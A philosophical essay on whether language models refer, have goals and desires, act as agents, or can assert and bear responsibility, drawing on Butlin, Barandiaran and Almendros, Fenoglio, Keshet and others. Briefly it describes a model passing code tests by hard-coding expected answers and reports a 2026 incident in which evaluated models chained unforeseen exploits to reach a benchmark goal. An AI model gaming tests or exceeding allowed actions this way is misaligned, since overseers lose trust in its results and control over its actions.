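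The gap in free listing is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because the last column compares the averages of two groups, and a single person's answers would match a group's average less closely. But that can't explain why so many models lean the same way. Chlapanis and colleagues found that base models were moderately closer to people than fine-tuned ones, so some of the difference comes from how developers turn a model into an assistant.

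These are differences in what models associate with a word. They matter a great deal if associations make up the word's meaning, but less for what the word refers to. A judge and a prisoner may associate very different things with "prison" but can still be talking about the same building.

### What is the vector for Tokyo about?

Suppose someone repeated the Tokyo experiment with every control one could ask for, and found that pushing the vector west reliably made the model place the city further west. Koch would say that the word "Tokyo" refers to Tokyo because of its history, whatever the probe found. Piantadosi and Hill could treat the direction as one of the many relations that give the word its meaning. Searle could accept the results and still deny that the model understands anything. Rhee reads such findings as indirect evidence that models have a derivative form of reference, not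 that they refer as people do.

The result matters more to Coelho Mollo and Millière, because on their theory a state that made no difference to the model's answers could hardly be about Tokyo's position. In their blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they say that a good theory of content for neural networks should help us predict what happens when we intervene on internal states. That is reasonable, but it doesn't favour their theory over its rivals, because anyone who knows what information a state carries and how the model uses it can predict the effect of changing the state, whatever they think the state is about.

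Their theory also requires the right training history, which editing a finished model can't establish. Watching the state form during training would help. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest comparing copies of a model saved at different points in training to see when separate facts about countries turn into something like a map. If the map appeared just as the model got better at predicting sentences about distances, and removing it undid the improvement, that would be good evidence that training had selected the map for carrying information about where places are. Researchers could also check whether the map puts Reno where it really is or where many people mistakenly think it is.

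## Does training give language models goals?

A model could store the exact positions of Tokyo and Vienna without aiming to get anyone to either city. To tell whether anything in a language agent counts as an aim, we need an account of minimal agency, the least that separates things that act from things that merely behave or perform a function. A heart can pump blood well or badly, but it isn't an agent. People make plans, feel emotions and think about their own motives, but a simple animal can probably act without doing any of this.

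### A bird that learns to eat red pellets

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that pecks at things as it explores. Whenever a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. Red pellets taste good, so the bird gradually comes to peck whenever it is in that state. On Dretske's theory its pecking is now an action, because it meets three conditions:

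1. An internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain type of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

The third condition lets Dretske say that the bird pecks because it thinks there is a red pellet in front of it. If the state had correlated with gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the bird would not have formed the habit. This is close to the teleosemantic account of the frog, except that the bird learned its response during its lifetime.

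Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why evolution or design couldn't take the place of learning. One answer is that thermostats and plants would then be agents. The scarlet gilia, one of Dretske's examples, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something in the plant must track the season, but it is hard to believe that a thought governs the change. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself. He accepts the learning requirement anyway, because he thinks Dretske's theory lets in too much even with it. (He sets aside accounts of minimal agency that focus on living things. Language models lack a biological body, as Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out.)

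Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet gave each category a probability for each picture, and an automatic procedure compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the network. Eventually some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlated with pictures of pandas and caused the answer "panda". Training had preserved this link because the pattern correlated with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions. But it doesn't seem to pursue anything, since it classifies pictures in much the same sense as a heart pumps blood.

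### Leaving the coin and taking the key

AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback immediately gives the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the system's output affects what it receives next, and the feedback is only a number, called the reward. A system that learns to play Atari games, for instance, receives the pixels on the screen and the change in the score. A move that scores nothing may still be needed to reach the part of the game with the most points.

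Butlin thinks something is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs for their instrumental value, meaning that it produces them because they help it succeed over a series of interactions. The learning process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function must be to promote a particular kind of feedback over the whole series.

Q-learning, a common method, shows how this can work. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it corrects the estimate using the temporal-difference error:

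R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new state, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there. The number γ, 0.9 in this example, makes later rewards count a little less. The error is the difference between what the action now seems to be worth and the system's previous estimate.

Suppose a game starts in a room with a coin and a key. Taking the coin scores 1 point and ends the game. Picking up the key and using it to open a door score nothing, but the treasure behind the door is worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, and the system corrects each one by the full error (real systems usually correct by a fraction of it). The system happens to choose the key in three games in a row.

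| Estimates | Pick up the key | Open the door | Take the treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After game 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After game 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| After game 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first game, only taking the treasure produces an error, 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. In the second, opening the door leads to a state whose best action now has an estimate of 10, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. In the third, picking up the key leads to a state whose best action has an estimate of 9, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. From then on the system will pick up the key instead of the coin, even though the coin would score more immediately, because picking up the key led to the treasure in earlier games.

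Other methods also pass Butlin's test. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each action. Other systems learn a model of their environment and use it to look several steps ahead. Butlin (2023) claims in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that these model-based systems can even act for reasons.

Butlin denies agency to a program that plans ahead using a model its programmers supplied, because it hasn't learned anything. This is hard to accept for an old-fashioned chess program, which compares moves by the positions they lead to. Choosing moves this way looks more like doing one thing for the sake of another than anything in the Q-learning example. Butlin says such planners have little autonomy, since their programmers provided the knowledge they rely on. This may show that the program deserves little credit for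 its moves, but it could still make them for the sake of winning.

A system's training history also affects whether Butlin counts it as an agent. Suppose someone records what a trained game-playing system does in every state, then uses AlexNet's training method to make a second network copy it. The two networks would play identically, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because instrumental value shaped its training, whereas the copy learned only to match the records. Anyone who doubts that two identical networks could differ in what their states are about will probably doubt this too. The case is relevant to language models because a base model learns to continue text that people mostly wrote for some purpose.

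### From base models to Smallville

Butlin concluded in 2022 that base models are not agents. During training, the next words always come from the document, regardless of what the model predicted, so the model cannot learn to exploit the effects of its outputs. When it later writes a long passage, its outputs become its inputs, but its training never rewarded it for exploiting that.

His 2024 paper, *The agency in language agents*, asks the same question about language agents, which have more parts. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it isn't obvious that these systems are agents at all, since they select their outputs by querying language models. According to a set of course slides, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, the paper's test is whether a system can change itself, in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to achieve them over several steps.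 This sensitivity to information must also explain some of the system's outputs.

According to the slides, a chatbot without fine-tuning is now a borderline case of an agent, because a model can learn from its prompt without changing its numerical settings. If the prompt describes two failed attempts at a task and one success, the model may continue with something like the successful attempt. Whether this makes the chatbot an agent depends on how systematic such learning is.

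A chatbot fine-tuned on human ratings, such as ChatGPT, is an agent in a limited way. Training can favour an early token because it leads to a better reply. But the training rewards each reply separately, not the conversation as a whole. Suppose a user asks for a train to Vienna without saying where from. A rater might prefer a confident guess to a question, and the training wouldn't reward the question for leading to a better answer two messages later.

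The generative agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 pass the test. They are 25 language agents who live as characters in a simulated town called Smallville. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes how they work. Each character starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. The program adds everything the character observes to a long text file called the memory stream. A language model rates how important each memory is, and the program puts the important and relevant ones into later prompts. The model also draws general conclusions from the memories, a step called reflection, and writes a plan for each day, which it can revise if something comes up. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

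Butlin counts these characters as agents because memory, reflection and an explicit list of goals let them learn which outputs serve those goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil more cautiously suggest that combining the same architecture with modules like those of Coscientist, an AI system for chemistry, could create an artificial agent.

Butlin's clearest case is a self-correcting agent. In *Reflexion* (2023), the agent writes down what it has learned from a failed attempt and keeps the note in memory, while the underlying model stays the same. Suppose such an agent selects the 7.10 to Vienna, but the payment fails because it has not logged in. It stores a note and logs in first the next time, although logging in doesn't by itself get anyone to Vienna. The note affects logging in as the temporal-difference error affected picking up the key. Since the model hasn't changed, only the model and its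 notes together have learned anything, so on Butlin's test the agent has to be the two combined.

Many models from 2025 and 2026 were also trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks. They look like strong candidates for agency under Butlin's test, though this is an inference from the test rather than his own verdict. For example, a model learning to repair programs may read the error log. Reading it doesn't repair anything, but successful attempts include this step more often than failed ones, so training makes the model more likely to take it. This resembles Monte Carlo control, which Butlin considers sufficient for agency. Developers may stop training the model before they release it, but Butlin thinks a system can still act after its learning has ended.

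A model trained only to copy another model's successful attempts is an awkward case for Butlin's view. It might read the same logs and make the same repairs, but its training would be like that of the network that copied a game-playing system. Butlin would have to say it isn't an agent, unless it learned enough from its prompt or its notes to become one.

### Passing the tests or fixing the program?

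On Butlin's account, a system's goal depends on the feedback its training promoted. If a model's feedback comes from tests on the code it writes, its goal is to pass the tests, which isn't quite the same as writing a program that works. A model that passed by putting the expected answers directly into the code would achieve its goal in Butlin's sense, but not what its developers wanted.

Butlin distinguishes this sense of "goal" from the everyday one of having a goal in mind. It gives a standard for judging whether the system's outputs succeed. We can't infer from it what the model would do in a situation without tests.

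A forum post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that to achieve anything difficult, a system must keep reorienting towards a target when obstacles get in the way, and that this is wanting in a behaviourist sense. One commenter defending the post points out that a system can want something without wanting what its developers trained it to pursue. The same discussion includes the claim that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or harness tries to give them some. *Position* (2025), a paper about language agents, likewise argues that problems with their continuity and consistency cast doubt on whether they have agency.

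The goal of getting a user to Vienna by noon comes from the prompt. Training could hardly have given the model that particular goal, but it could have given it a general tendency to do what serves whatever goal the prompt contains. Such a tendency would help a model trained on thousands of tasks, each with a different goal in the prompt, and would explain why the same model can book trains and repair programs. It is less clear whether a model with this tendency would also want the user to reach Vienna.

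### The man who turns on radios

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most leading theories of belief and desire imply that language agents, such as the characters in Smallville, have both. The table lists their verdicts on desire.

| Theory | What it takes to desire something | Do these agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | A state with the right content that affects behaviour as common sense expects of desires | Yes |
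| Narrow dispositionalism | A disposition to do what would bring the thing about if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as rational given the desire | Yes |
| David Lewis's functionalism | A state that fits what everyone takes for granted about desires | Apparently |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that science finds desires to have in human minds | Perhaps not |
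| Hedonic theory | A disposition to feel pleasure when the thing seems to be the case | Not if they can't be conscious |

The case for representationalism is unusually direct. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for a desire is a sentence in the memory stream that begins "You desire that". The sentence has content, and its presence there influences what the agent does.

A shopping list also has a content and influences what a shopper does, but the list doesn't want milk. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would answer that the list lacks the right surroundings, whereas the party sentence interacts with the agent's memories and plans as a person's desire would. This depends on what the language model does with the sentence. According to the slides, the program asks it what the character should do next. A novelist can answer such a question without wanting a party, and perhaps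 a language model can too. (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do add a requirement meant to exclude marionettes.)

Butlin agrees that generative agents represent their goals. He thinks this brings them closer to having desires than ordinary reinforcement learning systems, whose goals are only implicit in the reward. But he denies that representing a goal is enough for having a desire, and relies on a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is in a strange state that makes him turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He sees no value or advantage in having them on. His state combines with his beliefs about switches and moves his hand, just as a desire would, but it doesn't seem to give him any reason to turn on a radio.

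According to the slides, Butlin places two further conditions on desire. One is that desires must play a role in practical reasoning, where the process that selects actions can succeed or fail depending on how well the actions serve the agent's objectives. It is uncertain whether language models meet this condition, because their original training gave them the function of predicting text. They may also have acquired the function of responding to a stated goal with steps that serve it, but that is an empirical question.

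The other condition is that the agent acquires and revises its desires in ways that tend to make them cohere. In people, a common reward system, frustration at conflicting desires, and reflection on which desires to endorse all help with this. The radio man's state has no connection to anything else he cares about. According to the slides, generative agents fail this condition because their designers fixed their goals and reflection works on their memories, not their goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, however, write that the goals in the backstory can evolve and that reflection produces general conclusions about the agents' values. If so, the agents fail the condition less clearly, though adding a sentence about valuing friendship need not change what a character does.

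Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss Quinn's case, borrowing the philosopher Chris Heathwood's distinction between being genuinely attracted to something and merely being disposed to act so as to get it. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if its disposition comes from reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. This would exclude habits and addictions, but it's not obvious that it would exclude the radio man, who might reason carefully about how to reach a radio on a high shelf. They could say that having radios on isn't one of his basic goals, but then they need to explain what makes a goal basic, which Butlin at least does with his coherence condition.

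This condition may be too strict, however. Someone who gave up smoking years ago can still want a cigarette, even if the desire conflicts with everything else she wants and she has tried to get rid of it. Butlin could reply that she acquired the desire through a process that usually makes desires cohere, though it failed here. He is also strict about what counts as a desire in people. In a 2017 paper listed on PhilPeople, he argued that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire. So a system could fail his conditions for desire and still have something simpler that moves it to act.

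Another inference from Butlin's conditions is that the newer models probably do better on practical reasoning, because their training rewarded steps that served the goal in the prompt. The evidence on coherence is mixed. A single training process has shaped how the model handles many tasks, which is a little like a common system of reward. But once training has ended, a failed booking doesn't change the model's settings. A user can also type one sentence to replace the goal of reaching Vienna with the goal of avoiding it, whereas a traveller who really wanted to see Vienna would not usually give up that goal so easily.

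### Profiles of agency

Someone could accept all these facts about a system and still not know whether to call it an agent. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, therefore describes a system by how far it has each of five features:

- Goal-directedness is seeking out certain states and maintaining them despite disturbances.
- Autonomy is functioning without someone else's intervention, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
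- Efficacy is affecting the world without someone else's help.
- Planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time, and its minimal form is Butlin's learned sensitivity to instrumental value.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons.

ChatGPT scores low on autonomy in Dung's account because it does nothing until someone prompts it. A language model that only outputs text doesn't even have minimal efficacy, since a person has to act on the text. By this measure, a developer who connects the model to a payment system makes it more of an agent without changing the model. The account also handles the chess program better than Butlin's does, because Dung can say that the program has some goal-directedness even though it has learned nothing.

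Dung and Butlin disagree about what acting for reasons requires. Butlin thinks a system can act for reasons just by using a learned model to predict what its possible actions would lead to and choosing the action with the best results. Dung treats this as an advanced form of goal-directedness. He suggests that acting for reasons might also require beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and then endorse or reject them. A chatbot that writes about its reasons would meet the reflection requirement only if that reflection could change what it does.

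The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes three levels of intention. A traveller can have a distal intention to be in Vienna on Friday, a proximal intention to select the 7.10 departure now, and a motor intention that guides her finger to the button. A language agent's written plan and current command roughly correspond to the first two, but it has nothing like the third. On Pacherie's account, the agent could lack motor intentions and still have the other two kinds.

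In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency in terms of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They see little reason not to call a robotic vacuum cleaner an agent if it learns a map of the room and starts itself when the floor is dusty, as long as we remember how limited it is. They say the same of a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle. They note that people don't usually call image classifiers agents, because classifiers only predict and categorise.

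Such profiles make systems easier to compare, but they don't establish how much of each capacity a system needs before a booking counts as its own act. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. This alone doesn't rule out that a language agent acts, since a taxi driver acts even though her passenger chooses the destination. But the driver also has her own goals, which led her to take the job and might lead her to refuse a fare or go home early.

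## Must an agent or a speaker have something at stake?

A taxi driver who keeps taking passengers to the wrong city will lose her income, which matters to her, but a language agent that books a train to the wrong city seems to lose nothing. The agent may still have failed by the standard that its training set for it, which is all Butlin's account of goals requires. Other philosophers think an agent needs norms or commitments of its own, and some say the same about a speaker.

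### Swimming towards sugar

Embodied and enactive theories explain minds by how living things maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply such a theory to language models. They start from an idea that many definitions of agency share, which is that an agent acts by itself and is guided by goals or norms. Following a 2009 paper that Barandiaran wrote with others, they turn this into three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient:

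- Individuality: the system produces itself, or at least keeps itself going, and so marks itself off from its environment.
- Normativity: what the system needs to keep going determines what is good or bad for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its interaction with the environment, and regulates this interaction by its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the molecules it consists of, including those in its membrane. Without nutrients it would fall apart, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad. The bacterium also does the steering itself. A nurse's care serves a patient's needs too, but it isn't the patient's action because the patient isn't the source of it.

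The owners of Dennett and Haugeland's drinks machine decide which coin is the right one, but what feeds a bacterium doesn't depend on anyone's decision.

People also act for reasons that have nothing to do with staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros explain this by another kind of self-maintenance. A person's habits persist because she acts on them, and together they make up an identity that she tries to preserve. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher will work hard to get a paper right, even though her survival doesn't depend on it.

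### What a language model lacks

Barandiaran and Almendros hold that language models fail the individuality condition because people build them and keep them running. It is hard even to say whether the individual would be the network's fixed operations, the numbers passing through them, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. They add that a model's own activity doesn't directly affect it. This is less true of models trained by reinforcement learning, because their settings depend on which of their attempts succeeded. But developers still run the training and decide what counts as success.

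Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the normativity condition because nothing in a model deteriorates when it answers badly. The loss that training reduces is a standard set by the developers. They cite as a symptom that ChatGPT can often find its own mistakes when asked, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This is weaker evidence now that developers train models to check their work as they go. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that such checking only reproduces the structure of human purposes, which the model has learned from text and from its trainers.

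Suppose a company gives a language agent a bank account and stops running the agent once it can't pay for its computing. The agent would have to earn money to keep running, a little as a bacterium has to find sugar. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the agent makes none of its own parts, and that the company could drop the rule without changing anything in the agent, whereas nobody can remove a bacterium's need for food.

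That difference is real, but it isn't obvious why acting should depend on it. A person who could never die or fall ill could still decide to visit Vienna. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that her identity would still depend on what she did. But then the argument no longer depends on bodily survival, and we would have to ask whether an agent's stored notes and plans could form an identity of that kind.

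Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that speakers at a May 2026 symposium disagreed about how strictly to apply such conditions. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, used nearly the same three criteria and found rudimentary forms of all of them in learning systems, although designers specify the goals and draw the line between system and environment. Barandiaran maintained that current AI is better understood as intelligence without agency. The philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, since biology and upbringing shape people's goals too. Sebo's warning seems right as far as it goes, because showing that somebody else gave a system its goals isn't enough to show that the goals aren't its own.

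### Starting without being asked

Barandiaran and Almendros are less categorical about interactional asymmetry. A chatbot waits for a prompt, and its answer follows from the prompt much as a ball rolls downhill, with some randomness. But its output also becomes part of its input. They write that a model with added memory, plans and tools can partly escape this by reshaping the landscape it rolls through. They compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans.

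Some agents act without waiting for a request. One might check the railway's notices every morning, find that the 7.10 to Vienna is cancelled, and book a later train before the user wakes up. This agent depends less on prompts than a chatbot does, but a timer still sets it off, and a thermostat also turns on the heating without anyone asking.

An outside trigger doesn't by itself disqualify a system, because sugar also triggers the bacterium's swimming. On this theory, the bacterium is the source of its behaviour because it responds in line with its own norms. The rebooking agent therefore comes closer to interactional asymmetry than a chatbot does, but it can't fully meet the condition without norms of its own. So agents that start tasks unprompted don't overturn the verdict, but they show that interactional asymmetry adds little to the case against language agents. That case depends almost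 entirely on whether an agent's norms must come from maintaining itself.

### What the individual has learned

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a theory of agency that doesn't require life or consciousness. They say that things can be "up to" an agent because of a kind of autonomy they call authentic. A self-driving laboratory can propose a hypothesis, have a robot test it, and use the result to design the next experiment. It can do this for a long time without help, but people have prescribed what it does and how. An authentic agent's actions instead depend on what it has experienced and learned as an individual.

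On their model, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved so far), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can respond) and its environment, and they change all three in turn. For example, a cat that has come to enjoy pushing things off tables will look at a mug differently from a cat that hasn't. Its behavior also changes its environment, because its owner learns not to leave mugs out.

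Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms have this kind of autonomy, because how such an organism reacts to light seems to depend on its species, not on its individual history. So the bacterium, which Barandiaran and Almendros treat as a model agent, isn't autonomous on van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account. The two accounts also differ on language agents. If an agent keeps notes on missed connections and stops booking tight ones, its behavior reflects its own history, since another copy of the same model with different notes would book differently. This brings the agent closer to autonomy on van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account, though its history would also have to influence its goals, but it doesn't affect whether the agent maintains itself.

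### Whose sentence is it?

Barandiaran and Almendros call a chatbot an interlocutor automaton, a "library-that-talks", and argue that it can change how people act.

Barandiaran and Almendros use the term "midtended" agency for cases where an intention takes shape partly inside a person and partly between her and the software she is using. For example, a good autocomplete processes a writer's earlier documents and what she has just typed, then offers the rest of the sentence before she has quite decided what to say. If she accepts it, the sentence is hers, although she didn't write it. Clay also guides a potter's hands through its resistance, but it doesn't suggest a finished handle the way autocomplete suggests a finished sentence.

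This is a good description of something many writers will recognise, but it doesn't settle whether the software is an agent. They allow that another person could also intervene in someone's thinking in this way, and a ghostwriter who finishes a politician's sentences is certainly an agent.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle go further and deny that agency belongs to individuals, human or artificial. In their view, it is a status that people attribute to one another, inseparable from the question of who is accountable for what. The status can therefore vary with the observer and the legal setting. They draw on work by the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who study how people come to "license" something as an agent and found that some users experienced a chatbot as an agent while others didn't. They also draw on languages whose grammar marks the boy differently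 in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In Samoan, such markers give anthropologists clues about whom speakers treat as agents. Timaite and Castelle conclude that it makes no sense to describe AI models as having more and more agency, and they warn that such talk could help companies shift blame onto their software.

At least two courts have held organisations responsible for what their chatbots said. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for false statements by the chatbot on its website. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. Its ruling is consistent with a Canadian decision from 2024.

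These rulings are about who has to pay, which is a different question from who acted. An employer can be liable for something an employee did. A more serious problem for the social account is that enslaved people acted even though societies denied them legal and social standing. Timaite and Castelle could answer that enslaved people recognised each other as agents, but it is hard to believe that their actions depended on this recognition. The social account is more convincing about accountability than about action.

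### The last train to Vienna

Accountability is also central to the debate about whether chatbots can assert anything. Suppose a chatbot without tools gives a user 22.40 as the departure time of the last train to Vienna. The train leaves at 21.40, and the user misses it. Whether the chatbot has made a false assertion depends on what an assertion requires.

| What an assertion requires | What the false answer was |
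|---|---|
| An intention, such as the intention to get the hearer to believe something | No assertion, unless the chatbot has such intentions |
| A commitment for which others can sanction the speaker | No assertion, unless the chatbot can suffer from losing credibility |
| Only a function in a practice, such as informing people | A false assertion, if informing people is the output's function |

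The case for requiring an intention is that people can produce a sentence without claiming anything, for instance to test a microphone. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. The case for requiring only a function is that passengers learn the same thing in the same way from an airport loudspeaker announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) quotes Freiman and Miller, who ask why only the employee's announcement should count as an assertion.

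Almotahari replies that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, and that a cooperative speaker has a kind of respect for her listener, because she considers the listener's goal and tries to get things right for her. Almotahari thinks that anyone who receives such respect in a joint activity owes it in return, but that we owe language models no such respect, and infers that they don't have it for us. Calling their outputs "quasi-assertions" wouldn't help, because quasi-assertions either depend on cooperation too or pass on knowledge in a different way.

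The argument is valid, but someone who thinks that chatbots do take users' goals into account can reject its conclusion and infer that we owe them something. Almotahari therefore needs a reason to think that we owe chatbots nothing, and that reason can't assume that they lack respect for us.

### A thermometer with a complaints button

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that assertion requires both a descriptive function and openness to sanction. They think the outputs of a base model lack a descriptive function, but those of a model fine-tuned for correctness may have one. If so, the wrong departure time would be a failure by the output's own standard. They still deny that it was an assertion, because they see assertion as a social practice with norms, and the people a speaker deals with must be able to sanction her for breaking them.

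*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) explains what Butlin and Viebahn mean by this. Listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and fine-tuning on human ratings may make a chatbot sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for current chatbots. It would probably be bad for a system only if the system were conscious or cared about something in itself or its environment.

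They defend this last condition with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its reliability and it responds to their complaints, but it doesn't seem to assert anything. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that trusting an unreliable language model less, as we would a faulty thermometer, doesn't amount to sanctioning it.

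Most people will agree that the thermometer doesn't assert anything, but it also can't explain a reading, defend it against an objection or take it back. Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots do all of these things fairly well, and that they behave differently when a user asks for a story than when the user asks for facts. So the thermometer may fail to assert because it lacks these abilities rather than because it has no interests.

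Williams and Bayne themselves take a middle position. When a toddler answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!", it is unclear whether the toddler has asserted anything. Toddlers understand some of what they say, have a limited grasp of other minds, and can learn from correction. Williams and Bayne call them proto-asserters, and think chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mix of partial abilities. Their evidence includes a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in two Llama models' internal states that track whether a statement is true. Pushing the states along these directions made the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false.

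Some philosophers object that nobody can partly assert something, just as nobody can half-promise. Williams and Bayne's view is more plausible than this objection when applied to children, who presumably don't become speakers overnight. But it offers little help to the user who missed the train. If a toddler tells someone the wrong time, we look for an adult rather than hold the toddler responsible.

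### Looking for the adult

Perhaps a person or company makes the assertion through the chatbot. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. The comparison fits the chatbot in Hamm quite well, since a medical practice put it on its own website to speak to patients. It fits a general-purpose chatbot badly because, as Williams and Bayne note, nobody at the company that made it wrote or endorsed the sentence about the 22.40. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises another difficulty for such proposals, because commitments in speech hold between particular speakers. The company never told the user anything about trains, although she may be able to get her money back from it.

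The gap is most obvious when the user complains and the chatbot apologises. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a serious apology expresses remorse, takes responsibility and helps to repair trust, and that a chatbot only echoes what people say when they do this. They call the result bullshit. The case for requiring a stake is stronger for apologies than for assertions, because an apology is worth little if nobody is taking responsibility, while a departure time can be useful even if it comes from something that doesn't care about trains.

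Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, offers a more general explanation of the gap. People and chatbots really do communicate, in Fenoglio's view, but only the people decide whether an answer is correct, only they are accountable for it, and the answer has no standing until somebody takes it up. The wrong departure time is therefore not the chatbot's mistake. The user expected the sentence to come with a guarantee, and it came with none. A more capable model wouldn't change this. Being committed to a claim is a position in a practice where people challenge each other and bear the consequences, and no test of a system's abilities could show that it occupies such a position. (In the same way, we can't find out whether someone is a judge by testing her knowledge of the law.)

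This is the clearest account of why better answers wouldn't by themselves turn a chatbot into a speaker with commitments. But people can be appointed as judges, and the law already treats companies as able to make commitments and pay for breaking them. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position. If they could, a chatbot's lack of commitments is partly a fact about our institutions. The account also has an implication for language agents that deal only with each other. If two agents swapped seat reservations and the passengers ended up in the right seats, but no human ever read the agents' messages, the messages would have had effects without counting as communication, which is hard to accept.

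Fenoglio applies the same reasoning to action. In an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face reported in July 2026, models under evaluation pursued a narrow benchmark goal by chaining exploits nobody had foreseen. Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because people had set the goal and remained accountable. But if an employee breaks into a rival's office to meet a sales target set by someone else, the burglary is still the employee's action.

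Another response is to give the user something to check, regardless of whether the chatbot has anything at stake. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that in high-stakes settings an AI system should assert or deny a claim only if it can present grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined". Under this rule, a chatbot without access to a timetable would have had to answer "Undetermined" to the question about the last train, and the user's evening would not have been spoiled, whether or not the chatbot could assert anything.

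### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models aren't the authors of their outputs, and so can't be morally responsible for them:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent who can commit to its actions.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
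4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. So they aren't morally responsible for anything.

Keshet thinks that a model's output has no more of an author than an epileptic seizure does. Someone who hurts a friend during a seizure isn't to blame, whereas someone who deliberately deceives a friend is, because the deception expresses a commitment, however bad. The same prompt can lead to different outputs because the software samples each token, but Keshet says that this randomness "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship", so it doesn't amount to choosing between alternatives.

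That is true, and chance doesn't make something a choice, but it doesn't follow that sampling rules out choice. Suppose neurons fire partly by chance, and a random event in a traveller's brain tips her towards the 7.10 train when she was almost equally inclined to take the 8.25. She has still chosen her train, because she compared the two and would have stood by either. Keshet should agree, since he accepts that free will doesn't depend on whether our actions are random or determined.

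We can also take chance out of the model. Suppose the network gives the 7.10 a probability of 0.9 and the 8.25 a probability of 0.1. With ordinary sampling, the agent books the 7.10 in about nine runs out of ten. If the software always takes the most probable option, the agent books it every time. Keshet would deny that the agent chooses in either case, so his argument can't depend on sampling.

It matters how the model arrived at the 0.9. If the probability drops when the 7.10 becomes more expensive and rises when the user needs to arrive earlier, it responds to the things a traveller would treat as reasons. Keshet answers that the model follows statistical correlations and doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. But we can't tell what a network computes now just from knowing that it learned from statistics. Millière and Buckner make this point when they object to inferring too much from next-token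 prediction.

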